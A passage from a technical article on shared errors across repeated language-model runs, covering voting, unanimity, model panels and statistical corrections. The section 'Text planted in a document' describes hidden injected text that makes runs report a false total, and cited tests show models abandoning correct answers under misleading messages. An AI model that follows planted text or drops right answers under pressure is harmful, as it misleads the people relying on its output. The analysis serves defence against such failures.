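Subtracting one run's answer from another's cancels the truth $t$ and the shared error $b$, leaving only the random errors. A measure of agreement that depends only on these differences therefore has the same value whether $b$ is 0 or 100. Researchers could measure the shared error in the Fermi study only because they knew the true values.

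Gun proves the same for yes-or-no answers and demonstrates it by changing one rule. At first, only thresholds in the main body of an annual report counted. When thresholds in attached loan agreements also counted, the share of reports with a threshold rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, and the measured growth in such disclosures since the early 2000s shrank from about 13 points to under 8. The disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so the agreement rate alone would not have revealed this large change in the result.

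More elaborate statistics have the same limit. Gun fitted a Dawid–Skene model, a standard method for estimating labellers' accuracy from their votes alone. The model estimated a chance below 1 in 10,000 that a unanimous "no" was wrong. Gun's estimate from the full readings is about 5%, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 9.2%. The readers were also LLMs and may have made errors, but the two estimates are too far apart for that to matter much.

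### Wrong answers that gather on one option

A vote fails when enough of the wrong runs give the same answer. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) studied questions on which a majority vote over 20 runs had failed. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields and has up to ten options per question. For each failed question, they calculated the *wrong-answer concentration*, the share of the wrong runs that gave the most common wrong answer.

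On many failed questions, every wrong run had chosen the same option. Concentration was higher in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

Shen and Yao compare their results with an even spread over the wrong options, which makes the contrast look stronger than it is. Chance alone pushes the largest share above an even one. Twenty wrong votes scattered at random over three options would put about 44% on the leading one, not 33%. A vote is also most likely to fail when wrong answers coincide, so wrong answers are probably less concentrated across all questions than on the failed ones. Still, the questions on which all the wrong runs agree are the ones that more runs cannot fix.

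If $p$ is the share of runs that are right and $\kappa$ the concentration, the most common wrong answer has a share of $\kappa(1-p)$. The vote margin is therefore

$$p - \kappa(1-p)$$

Suppose 35% of runs are right. If 40% of the wrong runs coincide, the leading wrong answer has 26% of the votes on average, and the truth wins by 9 points. If 70% coincide, the wrong answer has 45.5% and the truth loses by 10.5 points. The margin is zero when $\kappa = p/(1-p)$, which gives these limits:

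| Share of runs that are right | 10% | 20% | 35% | 45% | Over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration above which the truth loses | 11% | 25% | 54% | 82% | Never loses |

If larger models do concentrate their errors more, voting is less likely to help on a question that a large model gets right 35% of the time than on one that a small model gets right equally often.

### First answers that survive the reasoning

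A long chain of reasoning might give each run a new start. Shen and Yao had two models answer questions immediately and then again with full reasoning. MuSR contains stories about, for example, who should do which task, and DetectBench contains puzzles whose clues are scattered through a text.

| Questions | Model | Wrong at first | Of these, same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 52.3% | 26.2% |
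| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B | 41.4% | 32.4% |
| DetectBench | Qwen3-8B | 43.5% | 35.5% |
| DetectBench | Qwen3-Next-80B | 39.1% | 34.9% |
| MuSR | Qwen3-8B | 42.0% | 61.9% |
| MuSR | Qwen3-Next-80B | 37.5% | 58.7% |

Reasoning replaced most of the wrong first answers, except on MuSR. The table does not show that the first answer caused the second, because a misleading question can lead to both. Some matches are also due to chance, since a random guess among three options would repeat the earlier mistake a third of the time.

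Asking the model to check itself did not help much. Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B choose between an answer it had reached partway through its reasoning and a different one it had reached at the end, without saying which was which. It picked the final answer in more than 95% of cases. On MuSR, it never picked the earlier answer when only that one was right, and its average confidence in its wrong choices rounded to 100%.

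### How often unanimous answers are wrong

Disagreement between runs is a good reason to look at an item again, but unanimity is harder to interpret.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran Qwen3-8B eight times on each question in four medical tests. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four models decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. For each of 93 contracts, each model judged one statement twelve times, three times with each of four versions of the request.

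| Task | Model | Unanimous items | Wrong among unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | Qwen3-8B | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | Qwen3-8B | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | Qwen3-8B | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | Qwen3-8B | 29% | 79.0% |
| Contract statements | Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 7.9% |
| Contract statements | GPT-5.6 Terra | 77% | 11.1% |
| Contract statements | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83% | 14.3% |
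| Contract statements | Jev | 90% | 20.2% |

The reliability of an 8–0 vote differs greatly between an ordinary exam and an expert one. A more consistent model doesn't deserve more trust, either. Jev, a cheap model that chooses among fixed options, gave the same answer across runs most often and had the highest error rate when its runs agreed. On 13 of the 17 contracts where it repeated the same wrong answer, the right answer was "not mentioned". A model that made this error in data extraction would fill in fields that the document leaves blank.

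Zhang and colleagues sent twelve identical requests for each of another 30 contracts. Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of unanimous answers were wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 5 of 29 unanimous items when the requests were identical and on 1 of 23 when they varied. The sample is small, but it hints that agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct when the prompt varies between runs.

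Unanimity at temperature zero is even weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that each of three small models gave the same answer to three identical requests on more than 99% of multiple-choice questions, but only 65% to 79% of their answers were right.

The figures for extraction are better. In the calcium study, 76.4% of values were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five and 19.2% varied. Even if the five wrong values always matched, which they need not, only 5.4% of unanimous values would have been wrong. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Romanov and colleagues corrected their reference data after noticing that almost all the models disagreed with parts of it. Agreement was also useful here because it exposed human errors, such as a wrong conversion factor.

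About 40% of the errors in an average single run were values that all five runs got wrong (calculated from the published accuracies). Majority voting across the five runs raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over a single run.

Runs can also be more reliable when they agree on a value than when they agree that there is none. When all four of Gun's models reported a threshold, the full reading confirmed it in 138 of 140 reports, whereas about 5% of unanimous "no" answers were wrong. This is probably because a "yes" needed a quotation that the program could find in the text, while losing information at any step produces a "no". For extraction, this suggests spot-checking the fields that every run leaves blank.

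### What a review of disagreements misses

More runs make a unanimous answer more reliable, but only up to a point. Suppose a model gets the same 70% of fields right on every run and gives the same wrong value on every run for another 5%. On each of the remaining 25%, it gives the right value 60% of the time and one particular wrong value 40% of the time.

| | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
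| Fields on which the runs disagree | – | 18.0% | 22.8% | 24.7% |
| Wrong values among the other fields | 15.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 6.7% |

Extra runs reveal fields with random errors because the runs disagree on them. Once those fields are excluded, about 6.7% of the unanimous fields (5 in 75) are still wrong, and adding more runs doesn't lower that rate because every run repeats the same errors.

In real data, the errors that remain after voting can be a large part of the total. In Zhang and colleagues' 93 contracts, items with twelve identical wrong answers accounted for 42% of Sonnet's wrong or invalid responses and 74% of Jev's. A person who reviewed only the contracts with disagreements would have seen none of these. In the covenant study, about one in eight of the reports that state a threshold received four "no" votes.

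How soon the runs agree also matters. In the system that Wang and colleagues tested, runs that disagree receive retrieved documents and one another's answers, then try again for up to eight rounds. The error rate was 13.4% when all eight runs agreed at once and 58.2% when they took until the fourth round. In a random pair of one right and one wrong final answer, first-round agreement was higher for the right one 67.7% of the time, counting ties as half. Last-round agreement was higher for the right one 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A program should therefore store the votes cast before any discussion.

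Wang and colleagues also tried to change the 746 immediate unanimous answers on MedQA, 100 of which were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of them. Giving it documents that argued against its answer, along with a neutral instruction, overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. Because right answers were much more common, the documents overturned about 23 right answers and only 12 wrong ones.

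### Frontier models on easy questions

Many of these measurements come from small models, but the strongest models also repeat their errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

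| Model | One run right | At least one of four right | All four right | If one run is wrong, chance that three others are too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | about 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | about 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | about 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | about 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | about 52% |

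GPT-6.2 Astra makes few errors, but it repeats nearly all of them in every run. A vote over four of its runs could raise its score by at most 0.1 points, because all four runs are wrong on the rest of the questions it misses. Frontier models fail at easy tasks less often in general than they do here, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong.

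The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with small changes to the wording or picture. On average, the five best models got all 16 answers in a family right (four per question) for 85.8% of families. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

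When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family of four questions, it usually made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. Repeated errors are therefore often specific to one picture or wording and do not show that the model lacks the skill.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which matters for anyone who extracts data from scans or charts. More reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families with 16 right answers by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 in vision.

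In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail. A model that extracts terms from contracts might report the usual 30-day notice period when one contract specifies 45 days.

### Text planted in a document

Someone who controls a document can deliberately cause a shared error by planting text meant for the model, such as a hidden sentence that states a false total. Every run reads the same file, so voting alone is not a defence. The outcome depends on how many runs follow the planted text.

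Suppose that, without the planted text, 80% of runs would extract the right total and none would give the false one. If a share $\gamma$ of runs follows the planted text, the right total gets $0.8(1-\gamma)$ of the votes and the false one gets $\gamma$. They tie at $\gamma = 0.8/1.8$, or about 44%. Voting suppresses the false total below that share and makes the attack more reliable above it. Shen and Yao derive the general rule for models that see a suggested answer before they respond. If the right answer would lead the suggested one by $\Delta$ without the suggestion, the suggested answer wins when $\gamma > \Delta/(1+\Delta)$.

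An attack that works only some of the time can make runs disagree, which is a reason to send the document to a person. If each run has a 20% chance of following the planted text and is otherwise right, five runs will disagree 67% of the time.

Nee and colleagues measured a related weakness, using misleading user messages instead of text inside a document. Ten models, mostly small or from 2025 and earlier, answered multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, the next message proposed a specific wrong option. GPT-4o-mini abandoned the fewest of its correct answers, 3.9%, and SmolLM3-3B abandoned all of them.

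Nee and colleagues did not test a vote under this pressure, and their averages are not enough to predict how well one would work. Qwen3-4B gave way in 24.9% of cases, but as with the earlier datasets of equal accuracy, the effect of a vote depends on whether those failures are spread over all questions or fall on the same ones in every run. To find out, a defender has to repeat the test several times on each document.

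The effect also depends on the kind of misleading text. Gemma3-4B abandoned about 70% of its right answers when the message said that an authority disagreed, but only 50% when it proposed a specific wrong option. The specific option misled Qwen3-4B more than the claim about an authority did. A test with only one kind of misleading text could therefore make a system look safer than it is.

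## What can reduce a shared error

Because adding runs does not reduce a shared error, a remedy has to change something the runs have in common, such as the model, the prompt, the document format or the calculation method. If the error remains after these changes, people can estimate its size from a labelled sample and correct individual answers.

### Votes across different models

Voting across different models may correct an error that only one of them tends to make. Suppose model A extracts a penalty correctly only 30% of the time, while models B and C are right 80% of the time. A majority of three runs of A is right 22% of the time, and a majority of one run from each model is right 74% of the time. If B and C made the same error as often as A, the mixed majority would also be right only 22% of the time.

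Romanov and colleagues also compared the two kinds of vote on a task other than calcium extraction. Seven models and two PhD-level reviewers read ten papers about brain organoids (small lab-grown clumps of brain tissue) and judged whether each paper met 23 reporting criteria. On the roughly 180 judgments where the reviewers agreed, a vote over five runs of one model matched them 89.2% of the time. A vote over single runs from different models matched them 92.1% of the time with three models and 93.3% with five.

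The 4.1-point gain amounts to seven or eight judgments, all from ten hand-picked papers. Each model also used a prompt it had written itself, so the mixed vote varied the prompt as well as the model. The 89.2% figure seems to be an average over the seven models, because five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone matched the reviewers 91.8% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who devised the two-run test) found a much wider gap. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, a vote over 32 runs of Qwen3-235B was right 43.3% of the time, while the combined answer of four models from different developers, each run once, was right 70.0% of the time. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for two runs of the same model and 0.47 for two models from different developers.

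Some of the scores in this test are oddly low. The four-model panel scored 36.9% on GPQA Diamond, while Shen and Yao measured 59.1% for Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. Something in the test's set-up may have lowered the scores, so the size of the gain may differ in other set-ups.

*LLMs as a Jury* also derives how often a whole panel will agree on the same wrong answer. Let $a$ be the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between two models' errors, and $s$ the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. For $M$ models, with $k = 1/\rho - 1$, the probability of a unanimous error is

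$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}$$

The product is the chance that all $M$ models are wrong. For four models that are each right 80% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 7.0%, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. If $s$ is 0.6, all four models give the same wrong answer on about 0.9% of questions.

The rate of unanimous errors was 0.4% on MATH-500 and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

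### How far the errors of different models overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

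Pairs of models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Mistakes in the answer key would inflate the result for accurate models, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error.

LLM judges show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The judges were five open models, each used with two prompt styles. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the formula for the effective number of runs, ten votes carried as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

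GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly more often than the best single model.

A larger effective number does not guarantee a better vote. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still lower than the accuracy the three frontier models achieved on their own.

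### When the best model does better alone

For three models, simple counting shows when a majority vote beats the best member. Let $B$ be the best member's accuracy, $D$ the share of items that two members both get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and $F$ the share that all three get wrong. Adding up the three pairs counts an item once if exactly two models fail and three times if all three fail. The vote is therefore wrong on a share $3D - 2F$ of items, and its gain over the best member is

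$$(1 - B) - (3D - 2F)$$

Suppose each of three models is wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, any given pair is wrong together on 1% of items ($D$) and all three are wrong on 0.1% ($F$), so the majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If $D$ is instead 6% and $F$ is 4%, the vote is wrong on 10%, the same as a single model.

A vote among arbitrarily grouped models rarely beats the best model in the group. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested every group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro. The vote beat the best member in 404 of 4,060 groups (9.95%), and on average it scored 3.7 points lower than that member. On TruthfulQA, with 22 models, the vote beat the best member in 4.68% of groups. Many of these groups combine a strong model with two weak ones, a combination few people would choose.

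A majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, probably in large part because the panel included weaker models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report that the vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. They attribute the gap to correlated errors, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But all the models had equal votes, even though the average model was right on only 74.6% of questions and the weakest on 57.7%. The vote still beat the average model by nearly ten points.

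At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper also presents as a sign of how much knowledge the vote wastes. That figure means little, because with 15 models and four options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, so some failures had nothing to do with the models.

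Four other studies allow the same comparison. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored panels of five models on ten benchmarks. *From Small to Large* (2026) polled twelve models on medical questions, and *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) combined smaller models on a different set of medical questions. *BioEVAL* (2026) searched for the panel that scored best on 359 bioengineering questions.

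| Test | Panel | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | All 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Ten benchmarks | Five models | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Medicine, twelve models | All twelve | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Medicine, twelve models | Best four of the twelve | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| Medicine, smaller models | Best-scoring group, three models | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| Bioengineering | Best five | 92.5% | 90.0% |

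The panels in the last three rows were chosen from many possible panels because they scored best on these same questions, so their advantage would probably shrink on new ones. In *From Small to Large*, the best four-model panel also cost 3.1 times as much as the best single model for a gain of 1.1 points, and polling all twelve models cost 10.2 times as much for a slightly worse result.

A panel is therefore most useful when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, or when there are no labels to show which model is best. If one model is clearly ahead on a labelled sample, it usually does better than the panel. Similarly, for numerical answers in the Fermi study, mixing models beat the average member but did not reliably beat the best one.

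### Consulting other models only on disagreement

Shen and Yao reduce the cost of a panel by calling on it only when a model changes its mind. Their method, DIA, works as follows:

1. The base model reasons about the question. If it becomes confident in an answer partway through, the program records that early answer and lets the reasoning continue.
2. If there is no early answer, or it matches the final one, the final answer stands.
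3. If the two differ, three other models solve the question from scratch, without seeing either answer or one another's work.
4. If at least two of the three agree on some other answer, that answer wins. Otherwise the program returns whichever of the base model's two answers has more support.

DIA beat the base model's own full reasoning in 12 of the 14 combinations of seven benchmarks and two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 73.8% with Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% with Qwen3-8B. DIA used more than 2.6 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning, even though only about 17% of questions went to the other models.

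The outside models led to the right answer more often than new runs of Qwen3-8B did. On the disputed questions from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, three outside models led to the right answer 54.7% of the time, compared with 24.5% for three new runs of Qwen3-8B. On MuSR, the gap was only 4.7 points. These percentages imply samples of about 50 questions each. The outside models include Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than Qwen3-8B, so greater ability may explain part of the advantage.

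Withholding the earlier answers from the outside models also mattered. When these models instead read both chains of reasoning and chose between them, they picked the final answer more than 90% of the time, much as Qwen3-8B had when it judged its own work.

DIA cannot correct an error that the base model makes early and keeps, because nothing triggers the panel. Stronger models change their answers less often. On MMLU-Pro, going from an 8-billion to an 80-billion-parameter base model cut the share of disputed questions from 17.4% to 9.1% and DIA's gain from 3.7 to 1.1 points.

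*LLMs as a Jury* describes a variant that starts with two different models and adds two more if the first two disagree. An error goes undetected at the first step only if both models make it. On MATH-500, the variant matched the full panel's accuracy while averaging 2.2 calls per problem.

### Changing the task between runs

Part of a shared error may depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Using several wordings turns that part into variation that averaging can reduce. In the notation used for numerical answers, split the item-level variance $A$ into $A_0$, which remains under every wording, and $A_1$, which depends on the wording. If $N$ runs are spread evenly over $W$ wordings whose errors are unrelated, the mean has

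$$\text{expected squared error} = \mu^2 + A_0 + \frac{A_1}{W} + \frac{B}{N}$$

Suppose a count of contact days has no overall bias, $A_0$ is 25, $A_1$ is 24 and $B$ is 16. Nine runs with the same wording have a root-mean-square error of 7.1 days. Giving each run a different wording lowers this to 5.4 days. Most of the remaining error comes from $A_0$, which rewording cannot reduce.

The new wordings also have to be good. In the earlier yes-or-no tests, Phi-4-mini was less accurate with three votes using random wordings than with a single run using a plain question.

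Evidence is mixed on whether rewording a prompt reduces shared errors. Hossain and colleagues asked some judges to compare two responses directly and others to rate each response before comparing them. They expected judges with the same prompt style to share more errors than judges with different styles, but found no difference on their main dataset. The contract study in the previous section found a possible benefit, but its sample was very small.

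Shuffling the answer options between runs counters position bias. If a model leans toward the first option, every run with the same order favors the same answer. Shuffling spreads those extra votes over all the options. With only two options, a judge that always prefers the first will contradict itself when the order is reversed, so the error shows up as a disagreement between runs.

A similar change can expose errors in document conversion. Some runs could read the text produced by character recognition while others read an image of the page. If the conversion has corrupted an exponent, the two sets of runs should disagree. The wrong answer may still win a vote, so the disagreement is more useful as a reason to check the page.

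For calculations, the model can reason in words in some runs and write a program in others. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on 500 problems from each of five datasets. Reasoning in words tends to produce arithmetic errors, such as 53 − 35 = 8. Programs calculate correctly but may express the wrong relationship, for example by dividing where they should take a remainder.

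| Vote over 40 runs | All five datasets | FinQA (financial reports) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 84.6% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Programs only | 82.9% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| Half of each | 85.6% | 72.1% | 76.0% |

Mixing worded answers with programs scored about one point higher than worded answers alone. The larger benefit was fewer runs, because in 78.6% of cases the first worded answer matched the first program's answer and the procedure could stop after two runs. Stopping at the first match between any worded answer and any program's answer took 4.3 runs on average and was right 85.4% of the time.

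When the two methods agreed, their answer was almost always "safe", which Saparkhan and colleagues define as either correct or no worse than the result of the full vote. But both methods can start by misreading a problem in the same way. In the paper's examples, both mistook a recurring pay rise for a single one, misaligned the columns of a table, or treated the year a company broke even as its first profitable year.

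### Removing the cause

A better prompt can improve accuracy more than any number of votes. Romanov and colleagues had each model write its own prompt for the calcium task and compared it with the experts' prompt on eight papers. The models' own prompts were worse in every case, lowering accuracy by 5.3 points for GPT-5.5, 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which skipped the web searches the task required.

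The field for the measurement method had the largest drop, averaging 27.5 points. The experts' prompt gave more explicit guidance on interpreting that field. In the same study, voting over five runs was only 2.3 points more accurate than a single run.

It helps to trace a few errors to their source before rewriting a prompt. In Gun's covenant study, one added sentence about financial tests inside dividend clauses might have corrected several of the missed thresholds in every run, but no prompt could have restored the passages that a program had left out.

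Arithmetic is best left to ordinary code once the model has found the inputs, as with the trial schedules. With 21-day cycles, a program always converts day 8 of cycle 2 into day 29, and a person only has to check the cycle length. Asking the model to write the whole solution as a program is riskier, as the lower MATH score for programs shows. In the Fermi study, a calculator made the estimates worse because the hard part was choosing the factors.

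Training a model on its own correct answers did not reliably remove its shared errors. When Shen and Yao did this with Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.5% on MuSR but fell from 71.4% to 68.6% on MMLU-Pro.

### Correcting an average

If the cause is out of reach, a labelled sample can still correct a total or an average. Let $\bar{x}_{\text{all}}$ be the average consensus over all items, and let $\bar{x}_{\text{lab}}$ and $\bar{t}_{\text{lab}}$ be the average consensus and the average true value in the labelled sample. Then

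$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{x}_{\text{all}} - (\bar{x}_{\text{lab}} - \bar{t}_{\text{lab}})$$

Suppose the consensus for 1,000 trial arms averages 62 contact days. Experts count the days for 50 randomly chosen arms and get an average of 49, while the consensus for those 50 arms averages 60. The consensus is therefore 11 days too high on average in the sample, so the corrected average for all 1,000 arms is 62 − 11 = 51 days. If the errors in the sample have a standard deviation of 15 days, the correction has a standard error of about 2 days ($15/\sqrt{50}$).

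Subtracting 11 days from the estimate for every arm would remove the overall bias $\mu$ but leave the item-level errors $c_j$ unchanged. An estimate that was 20 days too high would still be 9 days too high, and one that was 5 days too low would become 16 days too low.

For the same reason, a single correction does not fix a comparison between two groups with different biases, so each group needs its own labelled sample.

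### Correcting a proportion

For yes-or-no answers, the correction depends on two error rates. The *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of true cases that the consensus labels "yes", and the *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of the others that it labels "no". If a share $\theta$ of all items are true cases, the share $p$ that the consensus labels "yes" consists of true cases it found and false alarms:

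$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the consensus labels 125 of 1,000 court judgments as reducing a penalty. In a separate random sample of 400 judgments from the same collection, experts find 40 that reduce a penalty. The consensus label is correct for 32 of these 40, a sensitivity of 0.80, and for 342 of the other 360, a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share of judgments that reduce a penalty is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 10%.

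That means about 100 of the 1,000 judgments reduced the penalty. The consensus found about 80 of them, missed 20 and added 45 false alarms. The formula does not identify which 45 of the 125 positives are false or which 20 of the 875 negatives are wrong, so the dataset is no more accurate than before.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the uncertainty of the corrected share. With $n$ unlabelled items, $m_1$ labelled true cases and $m_0$ other labelled items, its variance is approximately

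$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

In the example, this gives a 95% margin of about ±4.2 percentage points. The 400 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 10% with a margin of ±2.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula can therefore be less precise than the expert labels alone when the labelled sample is drawn at random from the same collection.

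PPI++ makes better use of such a sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the method, which takes the share of true cases among the labelled items and adds $\lambda$ times the difference in consensus rates, unlabelled minus labelled. The weight $\lambda$ is set to keep the variance small. In the example, the best value is about 0.44, which reduces the margin to ±2.4 points.

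The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the labels come from a collection with a different share of true cases. Lee and colleagues show that it is still unbiased then if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both collections. The formula becomes unstable when $q_0 + q_1$ is close to 1, because its denominator approaches zero.

False alarms dominate when the category is rare. With the same error rates and a true share of 1%, the consensus would report 5.75%. Small errors in the estimated specificity then have a large effect on the corrected share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers' comments on a paper were similar, for 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 91% to 99%.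 If the model labelled 5% of a large set as similar, the formula would estimate a true share of 2.1%, but a specificity within that interval could also mean that false alarms account for the whole 5%.

All these corrections depend on the labelled items resembling the rest. If experts label only short, well-scanned judgments, the estimated error rates will be too low. Suppose the specificity in the example were 0.95 in the labelled sample but 0.90 elsewhere. The consensus rate would be 17%, and the correction would lower it only to 16%, when the true rate is 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the same warning about convenience samples, since the items that matter most may also be the hardest to label. The simplest protection is to draw the labelled items at random from the documents to be processed.

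### How many labels a guarantee needs

Showing that an error rate is low requires more labelled items than most pilots have. Li and Long calculated how many are needed for the 95% upper limit on the error rate to fall to twice the true rate, when the user has chosen the best of four procedures using those same items.

| True error rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled items needed | 8,917 | 4,076 | 1,387 | 571 | 201 |

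If the true error rate is 5%, for example, 1,387 labelled items would let a user choosing among four procedures guarantee that the rate is below 10%. Choosing among 24 procedures would raise the number only to 1,507. The number of items is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, because rarer errors take longer to appear.

These numbers are high, as in the pilots described earlier, because the guarantee holds whenever the user stops labelling. gpt-4.1-mini had an error rate of 3.9% on 659 GSM8K problems, and the guaranteed limit was 10.9%. A related bound, which requires fixing the sample size in advance, gave a limit of 6.6%.

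Testing a single procedure on a fixed number of new items requires far fewer labels. With six errors in 120 items, the ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is just below 10%.

### Checking by people

A person can correct any kind of shared error in an individual answer if they see it. The usual approach is to send them only the items on which the runs disagree, which do contain many errors. In the organoid test by Romanov and colleagues, the majority answer matched the reviewers' answer in 93.2% of cases when all five runs agreed, 65.0% when they split 4–1 and 55.2% when they split 3–2.

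However, these figures and the overall agreement of 89.2% suggest that roughly half of the answers that contradicted the reviewers were unanimous. As in the contract study, checking only the answers that were not unanimous would therefore miss many errors.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unanimous items as well. Suppose the runs agree on 900 of 1,000 fields. Reviewers check all 100 disputed fields and find that the majority was wrong on 40. They also check 100 random unanimous fields and find 6 errors, which suggests about 54 errors among all 900, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 110. The consensus was therefore wrong on about 94 fields, or 9.4%. Dividing the 46 errors found by the 200 fields checked would give 23%, which is too high because disputed fields make up half of the checked fields but only a tenth of the total. How the items were chosen also matters when reviewed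 items are used as a labelled sample for the corrections above.

Reviewers need the original document, because a person who read only the selected passages in the covenant study would have missed some of the same thresholds as the models. Romanov and colleagues required a quotation with every extracted value, so a reviewer can quickly check whether a value is wrong. A blank field has no quotation, so the reviewer has to search the whole document to check it.

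People also disagree. The two organoid reviewers agreed in 79.1% of cases overall, but in only half of the cases about tests of tissue function. Some models' measured agreement changed by up to 7.8 points depending on which reviewer served as the reference. Seven of the 23 criteria accounted for two thirds of the reviewers' disagreements. When experts can't agree on what a criterion means, it needs a clearer definition before anyone can say whether the model's answer is wrong.
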